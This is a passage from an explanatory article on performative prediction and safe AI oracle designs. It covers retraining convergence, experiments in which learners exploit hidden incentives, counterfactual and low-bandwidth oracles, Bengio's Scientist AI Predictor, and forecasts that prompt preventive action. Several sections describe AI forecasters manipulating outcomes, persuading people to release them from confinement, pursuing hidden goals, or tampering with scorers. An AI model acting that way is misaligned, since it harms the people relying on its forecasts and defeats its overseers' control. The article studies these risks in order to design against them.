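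*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) names both results. A model is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest expected loss after people react to it. It is "performatively stable" if it best fits the data that results from its own use, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. At the first bank, the optimal report is 65% and the stable report is 60%. For a forecast scored by a strictly proper rule, "stable" means the same as "self-consistent".

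Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if:

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, which is how far they can shift when the model changes by one unit. For a single yes-or-no event it is the slope of f, ignoring the sign.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change, and so how hard a shift in the data can pull on the model.
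- γ is the least curvature the loss can have. The more curved it is, the more firmly the data hold the best model in place.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability scored with the Brier rule, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of f is below 1, which is Banach's condition again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as the algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 result on public prediction, and point out that the theorem doesn't assume that perfect private prediction is possible.

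If the loss has too little curvature, retraining can fail to converge, however weakly the model influences the outcome. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a tiny fraction of that number, and the loss is proportional to their product. When the model is 1, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at −1. Once the model is retrained to −1, the outcome is slightly negative and the loss is lowest at 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever.

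The optimal and stable models are close together when influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. In the Brier case, Perdomo and colleagues' limit on the distance between them is the slope of f. That limit is 25 points at the first bank, where the actual gap is five, and 50 points at the second, where the actual gap is 40.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can satisfy the convergence condition and still lead to the worst possible loss. In its example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. It also happens with a Brier score if f(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p. Retraining settles at 50%, where the expected penalty is 0.25, and reporting either 0% or 100% would halve that penalty. 50% is the only forecast that tells readers the true probability, though a developer who cares only about the loss would still consider it a failure of retraining. Reports of 0% and 100% are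 each wrong by 12.5 points.

Retraining is a good way to get honest forecasts only when it converges. When it doesn't, it can be less accurate than publishing the report with the best score. At the bridge where drivers react abruptly to a forecast of 50%, retraining would alternate between 80% and 20% and be wrong by 60 points every time, while publishing 50%, the report with the best score, would be wrong by 30.

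*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when each new model is trained on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In Smith's election, where repeated correction never settled, the forecasts would converge to 50.8% if each were set to the average of the last two results.

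Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in their model, a prediction market also produces a nearly self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight. This is presumably because no trader can then move the price enough to profit from the price's effect on the event.

### Whether a trained system would learn to exploit its influence

To exploit its influence, a forecaster needs information that ordinary training may not supply. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable takes only the data that model produces, whereas finding the optimal model requires knowing how the world would react to every other model. A forecaster that has always published numbers near 60% has no direct evidence of what would happen if it published 100%.

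A model fitted to old data also gets no reward for influence during training, because its answers can't change outcomes that have already happened. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, nevertheless lists four ways in which a system might come to exploit its influence even if nobody designed it to:

1. The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to.
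2. Something other than ordinary training may select the models, such as competition between firms or a procedure that copies the best performers.
3. A model trained entirely on past events may behave differently once it is in use and knows that its answers have effects.
4. Developers may build powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradual adjustment of the model to reduce its error.

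The third route is possible because two policies give identical answers on every historical question. One is to report the probability of the event, and the other is to report whatever number will get the best score. Their answers differ only when somebody reads the forecast and acts on it, so the training scores can't show which policy the model has learned.

The strength of the second route depends on how much influence the forecasts have. Suppose two forecasting firms cover different but similar banks, and one reports honestly while the other always publishes the best-scoring number. If the banks react like the first one in the table, clients would need about 80,000 forecasts from each firm to distinguish the difference in their scores from luck. If the banks react like the second, about 400 would be enough. Competition would probably never reward a firm for exploiting a weak influence,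 but it could reward exploiting a strong one fairly quickly.

Hudson is most worried about very capable systems. A predictor that scores better when outcomes are more predictable could push inflation or crime towards more extreme levels. In the worst case, it would benefit from a catastrophe that killed people, because their behavior would no longer be uncertain. Whether any system would go that far depends on much more than the scoring rule, including how much it could influence through its answers alone.

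### Experiments on hidden incentives

The second route has some experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will face later. They call the incentive to do this "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal it, even with the same scoring.

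In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now. Ordinary training, which adjusts the prediction to reduce the current error, almost never led it to do this.

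Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Any learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 then had easier numbers to predict, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. With large populations, the learners often ended up exploiting their influence.

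The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. The learner is trained to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. Ordinary learners defected, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

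It happened even when the procedure copied learners after every round, which should leave no time for a learner to benefit later from cooperating now. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure was also picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators have higher scores. Relying on that correlation is the mistake of treating one's own action as evidence about something it can't affect.

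To test this explanation, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, without copying between learners. The learner was again supposed to consider only the current reward, but in three of five runs it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because there was no outer selection procedure that a developer could have identified as the source of the problem.

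The third experiment simulated a news website. The system predicts which type of article each user will click on and puts that type at the top of the page. Users become more interested in whatever they see there, and those who like the top article visit more often. The system can therefore raise its accuracy by making users more predictable or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Less accurate learners caused less change under population-based training than under ordinary training.

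The incentive may therefore go unnoticed until a system is good enough to exploit it. However, Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that the website's users would change under any of these systems. The experiment measures how much more they changed when the training method selected for accuracy over a longer period.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment would benefit whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the first two tests but didn't work well on the simulated website.

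All of these learners were very small, and researchers deliberately built their environments to let them gain from influence. The experiments show that a training method can teach a system to use such an opportunity without anyone changing the score. They don't show how often this happens in practice, and none of them involved a language model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that only a small part of the research on performative prediction includes real-world experiments. A direct test would be to train language models to forecast events that can't react to them, then tell some of the models that people will act on their answers, and check whether those models' forecasts move towards 0% or 100% by more than the readers' reaction would justify.

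## Training a predictor to gain nothing from its influence

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains from its influence only if its score depends on events that its own report has changed. A developer could therefore keep the scoring rule and change which forecasts it scores. One design scores only the forecasts that nobody reads. Another trains the predictor on a fixed set of past records and never on what happens after it answers.

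### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximizes its reward would give that answer to any question.

Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any reason to be accurate. The "counterfactual oracle" avoids this with a random draw:

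1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. With a small probability ε, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic scorer waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle.
3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

For an answer p, this gives:

Expected reward = ε × (expected score of p if the answer stays hidden) + (1 − ε) × 0

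The second term is zero for every answer, including one that would persuade people to release the oracle. Changing ε scales the first term but doesn't affect which answer is best. In the hidden case nobody can react to p, so the forecaster again can't influence the event, as McCarthy's condition for proper scoring requires. The best answer is therefore the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer, which is the no-answer baseline.

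Suppose the system hides 1% of answers, and the predictor is asked whether the bank will fail, where the risk of failure is 0.06 + 0.5p. The score is 1 − (p − y)², which is the Brier reward plus 1. An answer of 6% has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9436, or 0.009436. Answers of 0% and 12% each have an expected reward of 0.0094, so 6% is best. In 99 cases out of 100, depositors then read "6%" and the true risk becomes 9%.

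The oracle must not be able to affect the draw. This score is higher when the oracle's answer stays hidden, so the oracle would gain by making that more likely. Without the added 1, the score would never be above zero, and the oracle would gain by making that less likely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The only public prediction that would have come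 true for that company was 10.5.

### Questions the scorer can settle

Training rewards the oracle for accuracy only if the scorer can find the right answer in the hidden cases. When Armstrong later ran a contest for good questions to ask an oracle, he reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way to check the answer.

Scoring a hidden answer is hard when the client wants advice. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle whether a new treatment will work and would try it only if the oracle said yes. If the answer is hidden, nobody tries the treatment and there is no result to score the answer against. The hospital therefore has to commit in advance to testing the treatment if the answer is hidden. *Contest*, the announcement of the competition, applies the same idea to choosing a research team. If the answer is hidden, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and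 compares their work. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the funder would have to run this experiment for about one question in 100.

The client also must not ask another oracle the same question after the system hides the first answer. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle* works through a case with two oracles. The scorer judges the second oracle only when both answers stay hidden, so that oracle's best answer for the bank is still 6%. But when the first answer stays hidden, depositors will usually read the second, which raises the risk to 9%. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 9% + 0.01 × 6%, or just under 9%.

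If the client kept asking new oracles until one answer became public, each oracle would have to allow for the answer that people eventually read. The best answer a would then satisfy:

a = 0.99 × f(a) + 0.01 × a

This simplifies to a = f(a), so every oracle would give the self-consistent forecast of 12%. For the newspaper's bank, 10%, 60% and 90% would all satisfy the equation, so there would again be several correct answers.

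### A version without rewards, and a version with few answers

The same idea works without a reward. Suppose a program predicts the next observation in a series. Whenever the system hides a prediction, it adds a special marker to the record. The program always predicts the next observation as if the marker came just before it, and training compares its predictions with the observations that followed real markers.

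With the marker, the observation doesn't depend on the prediction, so the program doesn't have to look for a self-consistent forecast. Comparing the two forecasts, which would be 6% and 12% for the bank, also shows how much publication matters.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", picks its answer from a short list that people have checked for safety, such as "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on how well that answer turns out. For example, an oracle choosing from five stocks might receive 1 if its pick performs best over the next week, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0.

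Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers makes it harder for it to manipulate people, but its answer can still affect the event. Suppose three stocks would otherwise rise by 3%, 2% and 1%. If being named by the oracle adds half a percentage point to a stock's rise, the first stock will perform best whichever one the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question like this "top answer preserving". If being named adds five points, whichever stock the oracle names will perform best, so the oracle decides the result. They regard such questions as the worst to ask this kind of oracle.

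Some answers can only be judged by comparison. If a funder pays only for the research project the oracle recommends, nobody knows whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list of candidates and basing the oracle's reward on the difference between the two projects' results.

Splitting a long answer between several oracles can defeat the purpose of the short list. If five bits is the longest message people consider safe, one oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two oracles could together choose among 1,024, but the combined message might be dangerous. The client has to settle the first oracle's reward before running the second, so that the first can't gain from the second's answer.

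### How a long horizon strains the designs

The counterfactual oracle's goal must be limited to a single episode, which is one question and its reward. If it also valued rewards given to later copies of itself, it could gain from an answer that helped those copies escape, even though its own reward was zero. For a ten-year question, a hidden episode lasts ten years, and the developers will probably run many other oracles during that time. Any concern for their rewards would give the oracle a reason to influence what people do.

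The design also needs a scorer that nobody can manipulate. For a bank failure next week, the scorer can look up one public record. Over ten years the record might change or disappear, and anyone trying to tamper with the scorer would have longer to do it. For the whole period, people also have to avoid asking the question again and keep the answer secret, since a leak even in the eighth year would let the answer affect the event.

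Outcomes have to arrive soon enough to train the oracle. A 30-year question gives no feedback for 30 years. Developers could train on questions that settle within a week and then ask about 2056, but the hidden trials would test only the short-range answers.

Finally, the oracle needs enough hidden trials. At a hiding rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Hiding half the answers would reduce that to 2,000, but clients would lose half the answers they asked for. Training the oracle on old data first would reduce the number of live trials it needs, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for live evidence about long-range questions.

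The low-bandwidth oracle doesn't need hidden trials, but it has the same problems with long episodes and slow feedback. If the client has to settle each reward before asking for the next part of an answer, a two-part answer to a ten-year question takes 20 years. Both designs are much more practical for next week's events than for distant events, where people have the least evidence of their own.

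### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. The client knows when asking that this premise will be false once they read the answer. If the event depends on what the client comes to believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one the client is in.

The objection holds for a client who wants to know what will happen now. How much it matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. A counterfactual forecast of rain is as good as any other. But at the bridge where drivers react abruptly, publishing the oracle's forecast of an 80% chance of a jam would reduce the chance to 20%.

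A client who knows how people react can sometimes correct for this. If the client knows that depositors add half the published number to the bank's risk, it can work out from the oracle's 6% that 12% is self-consistent. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the client has to choose one, rather than the oracle. This division of work helps when the oracle knows more about the bank than the client does and the client already understands the depositors, but not when nobody understands how the depositors will react.

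For other questions, the client wants to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A city deciding whether to pay for flood defences may want to know how bad the flood would be if nobody received a warning, since that is the damage a warning has to prevent. A forecast that already allowed for the warning might show little damage because people had acted on the warning.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles asked what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work. Suppose a laboratory asks for the report that its researchers would write after a year of study. If the answer stays hidden, the researchers do the study, and the scorer compares their report with the predicted one. Otherwise, the laboratory reads the predicted report and may save a year of work. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply, because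 the laboratory wanted to know what the researchers would write if they had to do the work themselves.

### Training on a fixed dataset

The second design can answer questions about the world in which people read its forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, the central part of a proposed system called the Scientist AI. The Predictor is a neural network that gives the probability of a statement. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting assumptions, called the prior, on the data.

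In the training data, direct measurements, computer outputs and proven statements count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. A web page saying that the Earth is flat is therefore evidence that somebody wrote that, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training the Predictor to imitate people, because it might then also pick up people's goals.

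Training has to be "consequence-invariant", which Bengio and colleagues turn into three practical rules:

- The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Anything that happens after the Predictor starts answering questions can enter only a later dataset for another run.
- Training never rewards or penalizes the Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired.
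- Developers choose between versions of the model using only the fixed data, so they can't pick the version whose published forecasts later turned out best.

These rules remove most of the opportunities that Krueger and colleagues gave their learners, because a Predictor can't change a dataset that is already complete. But the rules apply only within a training run, so competition between suppliers could still favour Predictors that exploit their influence.

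The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If two possible futures have the same past and the prior treats them alike, swapping them should not change how training treats the Predictors that lead to them.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift towards +10.

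A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it would have to treat left and right as mirror images. If it pulled the marker from +3 towards +10, it would also have to pull it from −3 towards −10. But it could still pull the marker towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. Symmetry therefore rules out only some hidden goals.

The true posterior satisfies this condition, but a partly trained Predictor may not, because ordinary mistakes can favour one side. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training process be symmetrical.

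### Forecasting its own effects

A Predictor that gains nothing from its influence can still know about it. Bengio and colleagues treat the released answer as an intervention, not as evidence about the bank's loans. A client could ask:

| Question | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is failure if no forecast comes out? | 6% |
| How likely is failure after do(published forecast = 6%)? | 9% |
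| How likely is failure after do(published forecast = 12%)? | 12% |
| How likely is failure after do(published forecast = 20%)? | 16% |

Training can penalize the Predictor for mispredicting these effects, but never for causing them. A separate program then decides which number to release, if any.

The Predictor needs evidence about how people react to predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect events and including the results in the training data. They also assume that the causes at work in the future will be ones the Predictor can learn about from the past. If depositors start reacting differently, its estimates of its own influence will be wrong until a later dataset records the change.

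### The safety bound

Removing the reward for influence doesn't prove that training will never produce a Predictor with harmful aims. Hudson's third route, a model that behaves differently once it is in use, remains possible. Bengio and colleagues answer this with a bound that holds at every stage of training:

Chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

- A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. This allows for a guardrail, which withholds an answer when the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would add too much risk.
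- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training error. To find it, sort randomly initialized Predictors into groups by error, and take the group with the largest dangerous share.
- C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because training can raise the dangerous share of each group to at most C × R, so the overall share can't be higher either. The bound is useful only if C and R are actually small.

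The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes.

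They present this figure only as an illustration, but it depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. If one flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes together, the share could be as high as 1%. Misunderstanding a common form of manipulation might be such a flaw. The argument also covers only harms that require many such mistakes or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a bank run started by one small mistake by the Predictor.

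The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. This makes training unlikely to select Predictors for being dangerous, but it might favour some other feature that dangerous Predictors happen to share. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume a limit on C rather than proving that the training rules produce one.

The overall safety case also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer later events. Even if the Predictor matches the posterior perfectly, the guardrail has to be safe over a whole series of answers. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by about 2.7. And because the posterior depends on the data, it may miss a danger if the records contain too little evidence of it.

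Nobody can yet calculate C or R directly. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous Predictors with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of larger systems that use the Predictor to decide how to act.

The design is also some way from a working system. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the process that separates facts from claims, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. In their accuracy results, they assume enough data and computing power without specifying how much is enough. They haven't tested the safety argument on a trained Predictor.

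### Comparing the two designs

| | Counterfactual oracle | Scientist AI's Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask | How likely is the event if nobody reads the answer? | How likely is the event under stated conditions, including the release of a particular answer? |
| What training rewards | Accuracy on live questions whose answers stay hidden | Closeness to the posterior for a fixed dataset |
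| What remains exposed | The random draw, the scorer, the secrecy of hidden answers, and any goal that extends beyond one question | The data, the prior, the unproven limits on C and R, and the separate program that releases answers |

The Predictor can forecast what happens if nobody reads the answer, as the counterfactual oracle does, and also what happens after people read a particular number. But the client has to trust that the Predictor learned in training what each kind of question means. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that training on historical data can leave open whether an oracle predicts the real world or a counterfactual one. Stating the intervention in each question makes the intended meaning clearer, but can't guarantee that the Predictor learned that meaning.

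The counterfactual oracle has better protection against this problem on short-range questions. The system draws the hidden cases at random after the oracle has answered, so they are a fair sample of all its answers. If the oracle does well on a large number of them, its other answers to similar questions are probably also good forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them. Good scores on old records don't provide such evidence about how a Predictor will behave in use. Its developers could test it with hidden trials, but under their own rules they couldn't use the results to choose between versions of the model.

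The answer can do harm under either design, because depositors who read "6%" will still move their money. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, but it could produce one by accident, and the system doesn't check for this. The Predictor can estimate the harm that releasing an answer would do, so a guardrail can stop some dangerous answers, but only if the estimate is right.

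The Predictor's training doesn't have to wait for each outcome, which is a practical advantage for forecasting distant events. It could answer a question about 2056 as soon as training finished. But nobody could check that answer for 30 years, and training on a fixed dataset doesn't extend the reliable horizon.

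## Forecasting a harm that the forecast may help to prevent

People often ask how likely a harm is because they hope to prevent it. If they succeed, the forecast that prompted them to act will look wrong.

Suppose a city may run short of petrol next week, and a shortage would cost £100 million. The probability of a shortage is 30% if nobody acts and 5% if the energy minister releases fuel from a public reserve, which costs £10 million. The minister releases the fuel whenever the announced probability is above 10%, because the expected loss from a shortage then exceeds the cost of the release.

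If the forecaster announces 30%, the minister releases the fuel and the risk falls to 5%. If the forecaster announces 5%, the minister does nothing and the risk is 30%. No other forecast would match the resulting risk either, because the minister's reaction changes abruptly at 10%, like the drivers' reaction at the bridge. A counterfactual oracle would answer 30%, which is right only if the minister never reads it.

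The forecaster can instead give both numbers: 30% without a release and 5% with one. Both are right whatever the minister does, and together they show which choice has the lower expected cost, in millions of pounds:

Do nothing: 0.30 × 100 = 30
Release the fuel: 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15

The minister couldn't learn this from a forecast of 30% alone. The 10% rule is correct only if a release removes all the risk. If a release always cuts the risk to a sixth, it is worth its cost only when the risk without it is above 12%. At 11%, the minister would spend £10 million to avoid an expected loss of about £9 million.

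### When conditioning on the action works

As described so far, the petrol example meets the two conditions that Boeken and colleagues set for removing a forecast's influence: the forecast affects the harm only through the action, and no hidden cause affects both. They prove that, for a published forecast F, an action A and a harm Y, these conditions give:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

This means that once we know whether the minister released the fuel, the published numbers make no further difference to the risk. The right-hand side doesn't contain the forecast, so the forecaster can work it out without knowing how the minister will react. There is also only one correct answer, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose among several self-consistent ones.

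Their example is a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single probability can be right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct, and officials who read it will choose distancing.

Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If the forecast can affect the harm by a route that bypasses the action, some possible reaction along that route leaves no correct conditional forecast. Suppose motorists also read the petrol forecast. If they see a no-release risk of 25% or more, enough of them leave their cars at home to reduce that risk to 15%. Publishing "30% without a release" then makes the true figure 15%, while publishing 15% leaves it at 30%.

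Not every such route has this effect. Suppose the motorists panic instead and fill their tanks. If the published no-release risk is n, their buying adds 0.4n to the risk without a release and 0.1n to the risk with one. Publishing 30% and 5% leads to true risks of 42% and 8%. The correct numbers to publish are 50% and 10%, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. A correct pair exists, but the forecaster again has to know how the public reacts to find it. Publication also raises the expected cost of releasing the fuel from £15 million to £20 million, which the forecaster could have avoided by telling only the minister.

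The theorem allows the forecaster to condition on several things at once. Here that would mean four numbers, covering a release or no release, each with and without panic buying. If the forecast had no other influence and there were no hidden causes, all four would be right whatever the motorists did. But the minister can't choose whether motorists panic, so to use the numbers, the minister would also need to know how likely panic is, and that depends on what the forecaster publishes.

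### "If you do X" and "given that you turn out to do X"

The minister needs the risk given do(release). A forecaster who looks up how often shortages followed past releases may get a very different number.

Suppose the records cover 100 past weeks like this one. Nobody published forecasts then, and the minister relied on confidential reports about the local refinery. The refinery had trouble in 20 of the weeks, and the minister released fuel in exactly those weeks.

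| | 20 weeks with refinery trouble | 80 normal weeks | All 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortages if the minister had never released fuel | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Shortages if the minister had always released fuel | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shortages in the records | 5 | 12 | 17 |

The records show shortages in 25% of the weeks with a release (5 of 20) and 15% of the weeks without one (12 of 80). A release looks harmful, as new capital did at the banks, because the minister used it when there was trouble. A later minister who took these figures for the effects of a release would put the expected weekly cost at £35 million with a release and £15 million without one. That minister would never release fuel, and the true expected cost would be £30 million a week, twice what it would be with a release every week.

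Publishing the figures from the records also changes them if people act on the forecast. If the minister stops releasing fuel because of the figures, the weeks without a release will include those with refinery trouble, and the shortage rate without a release will rise from 15% to 30%. If some other forecast leads the minister to release fuel every week, the shortage rate after a release will fall from 25% to 5%. Conditioning on the action therefore doesn't remove the forecast's influence when there is a hidden cause, which is why the theorem rules hidden causes out.

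The probabilities given do(release) and do(no release) are still 5% and 30% in all these cases. Boeken and colleagues therefore require a forecast of P(Y | do(A)) when someone will use it to choose the action. But that forecast may be hard to obtain. Even a forecaster who saw the refinery reports couldn't calculate it from these records, because every troubled week had a release and no normal week did. The forecaster would need an experiment or a good understanding of how petrol reaches the city.

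### Asking what would prevent the harm

A minister might skip these questions and ask, "What would prevent a shortage?" To answer, the forecaster has to search through possible actions and forecast the result of each. Suppose the search finds these, with costs in millions of pounds:

| Action | Risk of a shortage | Cost of the action | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 0 | 30 |
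| Ask people to drive less | 20% | 1 | 21 |
| Release the reserve | 5% | 10 | 15 |
| Ration petrol | 2% | 25 | 27 |
| Ban private cars for the week | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Each row contains a forecast, but choosing a row requires a goal. Banning cars is best if the only goal is to prevent a shortage, and releasing the reserve is best if the goal is the lowest total cost. A minister who can spend only £5 million should ask people to drive less. The answer is therefore a recommendation, and if the minister doesn't state a goal, the forecaster has to supply one. That includes deciding whose costs count, since taxpayers pay for the reserve while motorists bear most of the cost of a shortage.

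Searching through many actions also makes overestimates likely. Suppose a forecaster examines 100 actions that have no effect, and the estimates of their effects have a typical error of five percentage points. The best-looking action will appear to cut the risk by about 12 points. Before spending much on an action chosen through a long search, the minister should have someone re-estimate its effect using new evidence.

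### What a forecast is worth to the decision

A forecast is relevant to a decision if learning it could improve the choice. The usual measure is the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice made without the information minus the expected loss from the best choice made after receiving it.

Suppose weeks like this one make up a fifth of the year, there is no risk in the other weeks, and the minister can't tell which is which. The expected weekly costs, in millions of pounds, are:

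Never release fuel: 0.2 × 30 = 6
Always release fuel: 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11
Release it only when the forecaster identifies a risky week: 0.2 × 15 = 3

Without a forecast, the minister's best policy is never to release fuel, so the forecast is worth 6 − 3, or £3 million a week.

Information that can't change a decision has no value for that decision, even if it changes a probability a great deal. Once the minister knows that this is a risky week, a refinery report would change the risk without a release from 30% to either 90% or 15%, but releasing the fuel is cheaper in both cases. If there is refinery trouble, the expected cost is £35 million with a release and £90 million without one. In a normal week, it is £10 million with a release and £15 million without one.

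A perfect forecast of whether a shortage would happen without a release would be worth more. The minister could then release the reserve only in the 30% of risky weeks that would otherwise have a shortage. If a release never causes a shortage, it fails to prevent one in one in six of those weeks, so the expected cost would be 0.3 × (10 + 100/6), or £8 million instead of £15 million. A study that only improves the no-release forecast for a risky week can therefore be worth at most £7 million.

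A forecast also has to arrive in time. If moving the reserve takes three days, even a perfect forecast of a shortage tomorrow is no use in deciding whether to move it. Keeping the horizon short can reduce the effect of people's reactions, but it may also leave too little time to prevent the harm.

### Epidemic forecasts

Covid-19 forecasters faced this trade-off. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared weekly forecasts from 13 teams between October and December 2020. The teams forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, but the study focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead to limit the effect of policy changes.

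Bracher and colleagues contrast such forecasts with "what-if" scenarios, which describe the consequences of different policies over a longer period. An official deciding on a lockdown needs something like a scenario. But most scenarios describe conditions that never occur, so nobody can check them directly against later data.

Case numbers were hard to forecast even two weeks ahead. On 19 October, several models correctly predicted that German cases would rise, but the curve then flattened, which Bracher and colleagues tentatively attribute to a partial lockdown and new testing rules. The median of the teams' forecasts missed weekly German cases by an average of about 11,500 one week ahead and 37,600 two weeks ahead. One simple baseline missed by about 18,500 and 32,700, so its average error was smaller at two weeks, although the two were roughly level on a score that also accounts for the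 stated uncertainty.

Forecasts of deaths did better. At two weeks, the median forecast missed weekly German deaths by 334 on average, against 835 for the same baseline. This is presumably because a new restriction takes longer to affect deaths than cases, since people die some time after infection.

The study shows how quickly a change of policy can make a forecast outdated. It doesn't show that the forecasts caused the change, because nobody measured what officials would have done without them. The new testing rules also affected how many infections the authorities recorded, so some of the error in the case forecasts may have come from the change in testing rather than from the spread of the virus.

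### Clinical models that lose accuracy by working

Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to treat. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more such a model and the resulting treatment improve patients' outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

Suppose a model trained on untreated patients gives one group a 30% risk of a heart attack. Doctors treat the group, and only 5% have one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that the original forecasts applied to patients whose treatment the model had not influenced. An audit that ignored this would find the model badly wrong. If its developers then retrained it on the new records, it would give the same group a 5% risk, doctors might stop treating them, and the risk would return to 30%. Lenert and colleagues therefore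 warn that refitting is not always the best response, and recommend including the treatment in the model.

A model can also stay accurate while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get it. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

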